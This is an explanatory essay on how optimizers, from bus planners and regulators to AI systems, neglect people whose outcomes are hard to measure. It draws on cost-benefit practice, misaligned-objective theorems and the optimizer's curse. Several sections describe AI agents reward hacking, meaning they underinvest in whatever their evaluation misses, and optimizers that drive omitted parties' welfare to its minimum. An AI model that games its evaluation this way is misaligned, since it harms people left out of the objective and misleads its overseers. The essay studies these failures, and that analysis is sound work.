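# Do optimizing systems neglect people whose outcomes are hard to model?

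## What would it mean for an optimizer to neglect someone?

An optimizer is any person, agency or machine that chooses the action scoring highest on a stated measure, called its objective. Examples include routing software that picks the shortest delivery round and a health ministry that funds whichever treatments add the most years of life within its budget. An optimizer can only score what someone has represented in it, so people whose gains and losses are hard to measure or predict may get less than they are due, even if nobody intended it.

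Suppose a city has the money for one new bus route. Route A would run along a busy corridor where the existing buses are full. Route B would serve a housing estate on the edge of town that has never had a bus. The council wants to make travel easier for its residents but has no way to measure that, so its planners score each route by the daily trips they can project from ticket records. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. The planners project 800 trips a day for Route A. They project zero for Route B because the estate has no ticket records, so they choose Route A. Route B would have scored zero however many of the estate's residents would have taken the bus.

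The commuters and the people on the estate are both affected parties, meaning anyone whose welfare an action changes, whether or not they use or pay for the system. A child whose bedroom window faces the new route is also an affected party.

### Four ways of being hard to model

The objective does not include the child. Even if the planners knew to the decibel how loud the buses would be at that window, the score would not change, because the number of trips per day does not depend on noise at night. The planners could help the child only by changing the objective, not by collecting more data.

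If the planners ask people in forty of the estate's households whether they would take a bus, then scale up the answers to the whole estate, the residents are now included in the score but poorly measured. A survey of forty other households would have produced a different number. Statisticians call this kind of random error noise, and a larger survey reduces it.

Or the planners may have excellent records of how everyone on the estate travels today and still not know how many would leave their cars at home. They can't reliably predict how people will respond to the action, and a bigger survey of present habits would help little. Masur and Posner (2016) use school lunches as an example of this difficulty in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*. The cost of serving apples instead of potato chips is easy to estimate. It is the difference in price times the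 number of lunches, plus an allowance for storage and bruising. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on the children, who may throw the apples away or buy chips from a vending machine, and even the apples they eat may do little for their health. When the US Department of Agriculture revised its school lunch rules in 2012, it estimated the compliance cost at $3.189 billion but gave no money value for the benefits, because it had no empirical basis for estimating how the better diet would affect obesity and other health problems.

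Finally, an optimizer may predict an outcome but have no way to add it to the others. Suppose Route B would let thirty wheelchair users reach the library without asking anyone for a lift. Adding that benefit to the total requires deciding how many commuter trips it is worth. Governments usually use money as the common unit. People often confuse quantifying an effect, which means putting a number on its size, with monetizing it, which means expressing that number in money. Masur and Posner give the example of a thinner child's self-esteem and energy, which are hard to monetize because they have no market and therefore no market price.

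A rule on prison rape that the US Department of Justice issued in 2012 shows that an agency can fail to predict how much harm a rule will prevent even when it can put a dollar value on that harm. Masur and Posner report that the department had a dollar value for each rape avoided but no estimate of how many rapes the rule would prevent. It therefore had no total benefit to compare with the rule's costs of $468.5 million a year. If the department had lacked the dollar value instead, it would also have had no total, but it would have needed a quite different study to produce one.

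### When money is the common unit

In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) distinguishes three of the things officials can mean when they call a benefit nonquantifiable. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein, a law professor, ran the White House office that reviews regulations.

The plainest meaning of neglect is ignorance. Officials may not know how many people a rule will help, or what the help is worth in money. Only the second is a problem with the common unit, since not knowing how many people will benefit is a failure of measurement or prediction. Ignorance also comes in degrees. An agency may be sure that a rule would save between 2,000 and 4,000 lives but have no idea which figures in that range are more likely. In Sunstein's view, even a confident single figure probably rests on a judgment of probability that nobody has stated.

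Officials may instead doubt that money is the right measure, even when they have all the figures. Sunstein imagines that people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. Economists call this sum willingness to pay and use it as their standard measure of a benefit. Nobody thinks the government should charge these people for access, but it is harder to decide whether to value the benefit at $200 a person, since independent access might improve their lives by far more than that sum suggests. If $200 is far too low, they lose out when an optimizer uses it, and the error is harder to notice than a missing figure because the total looks complete.

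The remaining objection is incommensurability, the claim that some goods differ in kind, so that no sum of money is equivalent to human dignity. Sunstein quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, overlooked honour and personal dignity and had far too simple a picture of human beings. Sunstein agrees that the goods differ in kind but denies that this rules out assigning them monetary values. A government that widens doorways spends a definite amount on dignity, whether or not anyone writes down the terms of the trade. A defender of incommensurability can answer that choosing between two goods does not show that the chooser judged a certain amount of one equal to a certain amount of the other. That seems a fair answer about people, but it helps less with a procedure that can choose only by ranking options on a scale of value. If its designers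 leave dignity off the scale, the procedure ranks the options as though dignity were worth nothing.

### A test for neglect

An optimizer neglects someone if it gives them less than it would if it had the same values but knew their outcomes. Someone who is hard to model is therefore not necessarily neglected, because the optimizer might give them no more even if it knew their outcomes.

Let vᵢ(a) be the effect of action a on party i, and wᵢ the weight the optimizer's values give that party. Ideally, the optimizer would choose the action that maximizes the sum of wᵢvᵢ(a) over all parties. In practice it has only estimates of the effects, and the estimate is in effect zero for a party missing from its objective. Suppose it picks a\* using these estimates, but would pick a′ if the estimates for party i were replaced with the true effects and all the weights and other estimates stayed the same.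 Party i's shortfall is then vᵢ(a′) − vᵢ(a\*).

Suppose Route B would in fact carry 1,000 trips a day, and the council values every trip equally. If the planners had known that figure, they would have built Route B, so the estate has a shortfall of 1,000 trips a day.

Giving people a low weight on purpose is not neglect. If a council votes to count commuters' trips double because it fears that employers will leave, the corridor scores 1,600, and the estate loses even though the council has its true figure. The estate's residents may have a grievance, but it is with the council's priorities, and no survey will resolve it.

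Bad luck is harder to distinguish from neglect. Suppose the planners run a fair survey of the estate and it returns 700. They choose Route A and the residents are 1,000 trips short, just as before, but the same method could as easily have returned 1,300. Nobody can tell from a single decision whether the draw was unlucky or the procedure was faulty. An optimizer *systematically* neglects a party if, over many decisions of the same kind, the party's average shortfall is above zero, counting windfalls as negative shortfalls.

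A fair survey also doesn't guarantee fair outcomes on average. An estate with 1,000 true trips should win the route over the corridor, which has 800, so a survey error can only hurt it. An estate with 600 should lose, so an error can only help it. Whether noise hurts or helps a hard-to-model group depends on which of these estates the group more often resembles, and some groups will do better because they are hard to model.

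In the council's case, "same values" refers to its wish to make travel easier, for which the ticket count is only a proxy. A firm that cares only about profit does not neglect its neighbours under this test, however badly they fare, because full knowledge of their troubles would not change what it does. Some readers will think this too lenient, since whom people care about may itself depend on whom they can easily see. The neighbours may still have a complaint, but under this definition it is about the firm's values, and better information would not resolve it.

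The comparison is also difficult in practice because it requires facts the optimizer did not have when it chose. Researchers can sometimes get these facts afterwards, if a later council builds Route B and counts the passengers, or they can use simulations in which they set the true values themselves.

### Government impact analyses as a test case

A regulatory impact analysis is the document in which an agency sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) describes the method at its core: the agency puts dollar values on the effects where it can, describes the others in words, and compares the costs with the benefits. In 1981, President Reagan ordered most US agencies to write one for every major rule, which then meant a rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year.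 Presidents Ford and Carter had issued similar orders, according to the magazine *Regulation* (1981), but the name "regulatory impact analysis" came with Reagan's. President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with one that is still in force. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave all agencies not explicitly exempt until April 21, 2025 to comply fully with Clinton's order.

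Regulatory impact analyses are unusually good evidence about neglect because they record an optimizing procedure that people carry out by hand, along with a list of its omissions, which the designers of a machine's objective seldom publish. An agency compares courses of action on one scale and ideally, in Masur and Posner's account, selects the rule with the largest benefits net of costs. When it cannot put a number on a benefit, it still names it as an "unquantified benefit." The usual next step is break-even analysis, which calculates how large the unknown benefit must be to justify the rule's cost. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October for a proposal on oil and gas wells, gives the projected gain in monetized economic surplus from 2027 to 2050 in one summary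 table and the projected increase in emissions over the same years in another. A later section discusses provisions that the agency did not quantify.

Whether an effect is counted in the total can depend more on the agency than on the people affected. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, in an analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, the EPA announced it would no longer put money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The health effects themselves had not changed. The agency's reason was that its earlier figures had conveyed more precision than the science could support. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". That is correct by definition, since a benefit can drop out of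 the total and still sway the decision. The test for neglect is whether it does, and the only way to find out is to look at the rules the agency goes on to make.

The comparison with machines is weakest here, because officials can override the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs to a decision, beside statutes and the administration's priorities, and the White House may waive the cost-benefit standard. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles at a projected cost of $546 million to $620 million, against quantifiable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. Sunstein recounts that it justified the rule partly by the youth of the victims and the anguish of parents who might run over their own children. Congress can also override the result. A 2013 rule on pilots' flying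 hours had estimated benefits of $23 million and costs of $312.7 million, and the department issued it because a statute required it to. Circular A-4, the official guidance on these analyses, says that nobody can do them well by formula, and Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, ranks that sentence among the most important in the document. Software that acts on its own ranking works only by formula, unless somebody builds in a step where a person can object. Neglect should therefore be less likely in agencies, and if an interest regularly loses even there, there is little reason to expect it to do better under an automatic procedure with the same gaps.

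Courts are another check with no close counterpart inside a machine. Cecot (2022) observes in *Congress and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that judges examine agencies' analyses to make sure the agencies disclose and explain their scientific and policy choices. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down a rule because the agency had put no monetary value on the benefit of lower greenhouse gas emissions, though Masur and Posner call such cases rare. Mannix and Dooling find in *Codifying the Cost-Benefit State* that neither the executive branch nor Congress has given the courts clear standards for judging whether an analysis is adequate.

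The prospect of a lawsuit also affects what agencies write down. An agency whose own figures show a rule failing the cost-benefit test risks embarrassment and a court challenge. Masur and Posner suspect that this tempts regulators to call benefits unquantifiable when they could quantify them. Some of the blanks in an impact analysis may therefore be tactical, so counting them could overstate how much regulators were unable to measure.

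## What happens to interests that the objective leaves out?

The bus planners' objective leaves out the child at the bedroom window. How badly this hurts the child depends on what the optimizer can gain by making the child worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation and proves two theorems about it.

In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one per attribute, and a utility function U measures how good that state is. U increases with every attribute. The possible states are those where C(s) ≤ 0. C also increases with every attribute, so the world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

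The person has to act through a machine and gives it an objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The machine moves the world through possible states until it can't raise the objective any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the machine works.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. To prove it, suppose the machine has settled but some unmentioned attribute k is still above its minimum. The machine could lower k slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this would leave slack in the constraint, which the machine could use to raise a mentioned attribute j. The new state is possible, and it scores higher because the objective increases with j and does not depend on k. This contradicts the assumption that the machine had settled.

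Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe attributes as things that one person values. The mathematics stays the same if each attribute is instead the welfare of one affected party and U is the total that the designer cares about. The theorem then applies to people whom the objective leaves out and who have something that the people it includes could use.

*Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) notes that optimization systems can leave non-users "outside the optimization model". One of its examples is Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, which according to news reports sent drivers down streets unsuited to heavy traffic. The app had no explicit way to get feedback from residents who did not use it. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) defines the resulting harm as how much less society benefits from the settings a provider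 chooses than from those it would choose if it knew everyone's welfare. This is close to the shortfall in the test for neglect, but for society as a whole instead of one party. The paper also points out that treating users fairly does not solve the problem. A home-rental site could accept guests of every background at equal rates and still disrupt housing for the neighbours.

### Four parties and one budget

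Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective but leave out diversity and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

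Suppose the four attributes are the welfare of four parties, none of whom can fall below zero, and the parties start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. These starting values are invented for illustration, and only the constraint comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The squares of the starting values sum to exactly 100, and total welfare is 16. The highest possible total is 20, with each party at 5.

An optimizer that maximizes the combined welfare of only the first two parties ends at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. If it raises the first two together and lowers the other two together, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, so the total for all four rises from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1. A designer who checked the total halfway would conclude that the objective was working well, although the third and fourth parties had been losing since the first step.

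The third party's fall from 7 to 0 overstates how much the optimizer neglects it. If the objective had also counted the third party, but still not the fourth, the three counted parties would have ended at 5.77 each, so the third party's shortfall is 5.77. It would have lost the other 1.23 anyway, because the optimizer values the counted parties equally and the third party started with more than an equal share.

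A party that the objective omits may still carry some weight. For example, bus planners dislike waking children even when nobody scores them on it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designer wants. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and anything the evaluation misses keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, and that the designer ends up worse off than with the ideal allocation. The four-party example fits their model if each party's welfare is the square root of the effort spent on it and there are 100 units of effort to share.

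| Weight on each omitted party | Each named party gets | Each omitted party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.73 | 19.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.48 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 |

If the optimizer gives the omitted parties 10% too little weight, the total drops by only 0.03, but each of them loses 0.27. Kulynych and colleagues derive a similar pattern for a broad class of utility functions. When the provider is slightly wrong about social benefit, the loss to society grows roughly with the square of the error. Someone who audits only the total could easily miss a moderate bias against one party.

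### When the total can fall without limit

In the four-party example, the damage stops at 14.1 because nobody can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers parties who can fall much further. For any level of total utility, however low, and any attribute that an objective leaves out, optimization will eventually push the total to that level or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

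The theorem holds if and only if, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Compact means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the condition as meaning that the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if you push it far enough in any direction. This tends to happen when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of something else.

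For example, suppose two parties have welfare a and b, and the resources each party needs double with every extra unit of welfare, so that 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ can be at most 16. Both start at 3. An optimizer that maximizes only a will lower b as far as it can. If b falls to 0, a rises to 3.91. If b falls to −10, a rises to 3.9999 and total welfare is about −6. The first party can never gain a full unit, but the optimizer keeps taking from the second because even a tiny increase in a improves its objective, however much b falls.

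The condition fails if welfare can be transferred between the parties one for one. Suppose their welfare levels, a and b, can add up to at most 6. An optimizer that leaves out the second party can then raise a to 1,000 by lowering b to −994, which ruins that party while the total stays at 6. Theorem 1 is therefore more relevant for anyone concerned about the omitted party.

Theorem 1 does not prove neglect either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that its outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose each unit of welfare takes 1 unit of resources for one party and 10 for another, and the optimizer has 10 units of resources. To maximize total welfare, it should give everything to the first party, even if it values both equally. The second party ends at its minimum whether or not the objective includes it, so it has no shortfall by the test for neglect.

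### Workers with more than one task

Economists studied a similar problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same tradition of principal-agent theory, the study of how to design rewards based on imperfect measures.

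Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask why contracts for home remodelling so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. In their model, a homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives the contractor a reason to put all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

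The result changes when the tasks help each other. If the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks compete for a teacher's energy and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. Suppose instead that teaching basic skills, which the school can measure, makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, which it can't. If the ratio is then −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding the teaching of basic skills also helps the teaching of higher-order thinking.

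Some evidence suggests that firms behave as this theory predicts. In studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, electronics companies tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent representatives when they found it hard to measure individual sales. Under the theory, employees have weaker incentives than independent contractors, so firms should prefer employees when performance is hard to measure. The studies do not directly show that customers or colleagues were treated better as a result.

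A flat fee works because the contractor will do some careful work without being rewarded for it. Software that chooses only by score will do nothing for anyone the score leaves out unless its designers add another basis for its choices. Deleting the objective wouldn't have the benefit of a flat fee, because the software would then have no basis for choosing at all. The closest equivalent is to make the software optimize the objective less strongly.

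### Machine learning and easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning favors goals whose results are easy to measure. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or use a model of Bob to find a message that will work. If you want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error is not enough, because you can't see soon enough which attempts helped. Similarly, a police force can quickly find out whether reported crime has fallen, but it is harder to tell whether the force has prevented crime or discouraged people from reporting it.

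People already find it easier to pursue measurable goals than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and search a vast range of actions. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, Christiano adds that organizations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure. The argument doesn't require competition to become fiercer.

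In Christiano's account, people notice the early failures and improve the proxies, so things go well for a while. Later the systems become too complex for people to correct without automated help, and that help also optimizes for something easy to measure. Wang and Huang give one reason why evaluation might fall behind. If an agent has T tools, the number of tool pairs that could interact grows roughly with the square of T. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of quality dimensions that evaluation covers falls toward zero.

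The weak point in Christiano's argument is its assumption that measurement will not keep up with optimization. Machine learning can also make some neglected outcomes easier to measure, for instance by summarizing thousands of written complaints that no official had time to read. A party would lose ground only if optimization improved faster than the measurement of that party's interests, and Christiano offers no data on the two rates. Wang and Huang's result has a similar gap. It concerns the number of dimensions and not their importance, so an evaluator could miss most pairs of tools and still cover the few that matter.

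### How much would the designer have to specify?

A designer who learns of an omitted party can add it to the objective, and enough such corrections might make the objective safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the information this would require, for objectives that depend only on outcomes and stay fixed once specified.

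In Marklund and colleagues' model, competence makes the wrong objective dangerous. They compare two kinds of machine. One acts without knowing anything about its surroundings or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little harm. The other understands its surroundings perfectly and pursues an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They define catastrophe as performance below a chosen threshold that lies between the performance of these two machines.

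They prove that an objective can keep a highly capable machine above the threshold only if it carries at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. D is how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When p is small, the designer has to specify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

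The size of this minimum depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than many phone photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

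Their theorem also assumes that the machine can infer nothing about one outcome from what it learns about another. Human preferences have more structure, so a council that objects to waking one child will object to waking the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to a machine that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they argue that the requirement could still be enormous. They leave more realistic generalization to future work. They also acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign.

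When an objective leaves out someone's interests, the designer can usually fix a particular failure after someone identifies it, but there may be too many possible failures to list in advance. People whose outcomes are hard to model are at a disadvantage because the harm they suffer is less likely to show up in the designer's data.

Including everyone's interests in the objective may not be enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that drop attributes entirely. An objective could instead include every attribute but represent people's values too simply. Cross and colleagues show that such objectives can also be catastrophic.

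They also give a simpler example, in which a machine controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The objective matches human values on the three safe settings but gives the collision the highest score. It would pass any check that tolerates one error in four, yet a strong optimizer would choose the collision. The example doesn't show how often training would produce such an objective.

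### When the theorems do not apply

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy's effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Four features of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are often missing in practice.

Their single constraint ties all the attributes together, so taking from one party always leaves more for another. Often there is no such shared resource. A chess program cannot improve its play by making the neighbours worse off, so its objective does not push their welfare to a minimum. The objective does not favour helping them either, and such an omission can matter when helping would not worsen a system's performance. Suppose two streets are equally fast and one passes a school. Delivery software that picks between them at random will send about half the vans past the school, whereas software that also counted the pupils' safety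 would send none.

An optimizer can also make an omitted party better off and still neglect it, when that party's interests align with those the optimizer counts. Suppose a regulator is deciding how much to clean a river, and x units of cleaning cost x². Each unit is worth 10 to a town whose benefits the regulator counts and 6 to a village whose benefits it does not. The regulator maximizes 10x − x² and chooses 5 units, which gives the village a benefit of 30. If it had counted the village, it would have maximized 16x − x², chosen 8 units and given the village 48. The village does far better than Theorem 1 would suggest, because making it worse off would do nothing for the town, but it still has a shortfall of 18.

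The omitted party's minimum may be tolerable. If a law in the four-party example kept everyone at 4 or above, an optimizer that counted only the first two parties would end at 5.83, 5.83, 4 and 4. The total would be 19.7, close to the best possible 20. A ban on night buses would similarly protect the sleeping child, and nobody would have to decide how many commuter trips a night's sleep is worth. Such rules protect people only from the harms they specify.

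Finally, the optimizer may stop early or have few actions to choose from. A council choosing between two bus routes cannot search every timetable for one that sacrifices residents to save commuters a few seconds. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information can do better than an uninformed machine if the optimizer follows it weakly enough. How much stopping early helps depends on the starting point. When the four parties begin at 1, 1, 7 and 7, stopping at 5 each gives the best possible result. If they had begun at 5 each, every step toward the first two parties' goal would have lowered the total. Revising the objective along the way or limiting the machine's impact on unmentioned attributes can also prevent the worst outcomes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

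People living on the streets where Waze sent drivers had few of these protections. They shared those streets with the drivers, so a faster trip for a driver could mean more traffic outside someone's home. The app could also keep looking for shortcuts as conditions changed. Overdorf and colleagues report that some residents responded by falsely telling the app that their streets were closed or congested. The app's objective included drivers' travel time but not residents' welfare, and a false report could make a street look slow.

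## If a party is counted but measured poorly, does it lose?

Some people are included in the objective, unlike the residents Waze left out, but are measured badly. The bus planners, for example, survey only forty of the estate's households. Poor measurement can hurt or help these people, depending on how the optimizer treats uncertainty and how many people it can select.

Suppose a city has home-care places for 10% of applicants and wants to help those with the greatest need. Half of the applicants are established residents whom nurses have assessed four times, and the other half are newcomers assessed once. In both groups, true need follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each assessment equals the person's true need plus random noise with a variance of 1. Averaging four assessments cuts the noise variance to 0.25, so the city's measurements are unbiased for both groups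 but fairly precise for established residents and noisy for newcomers.

### Four ways to score an uncertain applicant

The simplest rule takes the signals at face value and gives the places to the people with the highest ones.

A more careful city would pull each signal toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. When the average need is 0 and its variance is 1, the best estimate of a person's need is

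r × signal, where r = 1/(1 + noise variance).

This makes r 0.8 for established residents and 0.5 for newcomers. Newcomers' signals have a variance of 2, and half of that is noise, so newcomers who score 2 have an average need of 1, compared with 1.6 for established residents with the same score.

The uncertainty that remains after shrinkage has variance 1 − r, so its standard deviation is about 0.45 for an established resident and 0.71 for a newcomer. A cautious city might subtract half of this standard deviation from each person's estimate. A city that wanted to learn more about the people it knows least might instead add the same amount as an exploration bonus.

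| Rule | Established residents who get a place | Newcomers who get a place | Average need of those who get a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal at face value | 7.4% | 12.6% | 1.36 |
| Shrinkage | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.42 |
| Shrinkage minus half a standard deviation | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.42 |
| Shrinkage plus half a standard deviation | 11.2% | 8.8% | 1.42 |

If the city knew everyone's true need, it would select 10% of each group, and their average need would be 1.75.

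Newcomers do well when signals are taken at face value because their signals are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.41 compared with 1.12 for established residents, so more of them have very high scores. Shrinkage reverses this by reducing the standard deviation to 0.71 for newcomers and 0.89 for established residents, so few newcomers have very high estimates.

The three rules that use shrinkage are almost equally good at finding need, with averages that differ by less than 0.005, but the newcomers' share of all places ranges from 30% to 44%. A city that judged the rules only by the total need they met would have little reason to prefer any of them, although the choice matters a great deal to newcomers.

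The advantage reverses when places are plentiful. If the city selects 90% of applicants, it rejects the 10% with the lowest scores. If it takes signals at face value, the newcomers' wider spread also puts more of them at the bottom, so the city selects 92.6% of established residents and 87.4% of newcomers. Shrinkage swaps these figures, because few newcomers have a very low estimate. If the city selects exactly half of all applicants, both rules select half of each group.

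In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove a general result for a selector that takes noisy signals of merit at face value. If merit follows the same normal distribution in both groups, the selector takes a larger share of the noisier group than of the other group when it selects fewer than half of the candidates, and a smaller share when it selects more than half. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) prove the opposite for a selector that knows how noisy each group's signals are and correctly shrinks them toward the mean.

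Evaluators often judge some groups more precisely than others. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that college recruiters may judge applicants from schools in their own country more accurately than applicants from abroad. Firms may also have less experience of judging women for top jobs. From 2016 to 2020, only one of France's 40 largest listed companies had a woman as chief executive. When evaluators judge a group less precisely because they have seen few past cases, that group will usually be a minority. A group can also be harder to judge because its members' test performance varies more from day to day, and that group may be the majority.

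### Why noisy options look so good

Newcomers' success under the face-value rule is an instance of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect a disappointment of 0.85. With ten such options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

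Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

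When the city takes signals at face value, the newcomers it selects have an average signal of 2.32 but an average need of only 1.16. For established residents, the figures are 2.12 and 1.69. The gap is larger for newcomers because their high signals are due more to luck.

The curse is smaller when the options actually differ in value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time. The original paper put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.22, but in a 2007 correction Smith and Winkler raised it to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation.

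An option can turn out worse than estimated and still be the best one available. If every estimate is equally noisy and the decision maker expected the same of each option beforehand, shrinkage lowers all the high estimates without changing their order. It can change the decision only when some estimates are noisier than others, or when the decision maker expected more of some options from the start. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an almost exact label of 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. Anyone who takes the labels at face value will choose the box labeled 60, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

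The curse can also inflate the reported gains of AI systems. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves prompts by testing several candidates in each round and keeping the one with the largest measured gain. Compounding those gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%, a figure the developers call optimistically biased. To adjust it, they shrink the winner's gain in each round toward an average fitted across all the candidates, but the system still chooses by the unadjusted gains.

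Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the decision maker expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply those expectations. If they are wrong, the correction can create a new bias. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinkage is the best estimator at every noise level when its assumptions are exactly right, but it pulls estimates down too far when true effects are larger than assumed.

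A false stereotype does more damage to people whom the optimizer measures poorly, because there is less individual evidence to correct it. Suppose newcomers' average need is really 0.5, but the city assumes it is 0. With shrinkage, the city then underestimates their need by 0.25 on average. If it made the same mistake about established residents, it would underestimate their need by only 0.1, because it relies more on their own signals.

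### Employers who cannot judge everyone equally well

Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for an employer treating people differently because of what it knows or believes about their group, rather than out of dislike. Emelianov and colleagues trace the version in which measurements are noisier for some groups than for others to a 1972 paper by Edmund Phelps.

In Phelps's model, workers from two groups have the same distribution of productivity, but employers can measure it more precisely in one group. Employers pay each worker the productivity they expect given the worker's test score. Because of shrinkage, workers from different groups with equal scores get unequal pay. With the numbers from the home-care example, a high scorer from the noisy group would get 1.0, while an equally high scorer from the precise group would get 1.6. For workers who scored equally far below the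 mean, the one from the noisy group would get 0.6 more.

These gains and losses cancel out, so both groups earn the same on average. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain emphasized this in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) and doubted that the model explained differences in average pay between groups. They showed that such differences would appear if employers disliked risk and paid less when they were unsure of a worker's productivity. Subtracting part of the remaining uncertainty in the home-care example is the same kind of penalty.

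Even if employers don't dislike risk, group averages can differ when jobs are limited. In Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch's model, from *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (1996), employers have no preference for their own group and know that the groups are equally able, but they can judge applicants from their own background more accurately. When an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that person is likely to share the employer's background.

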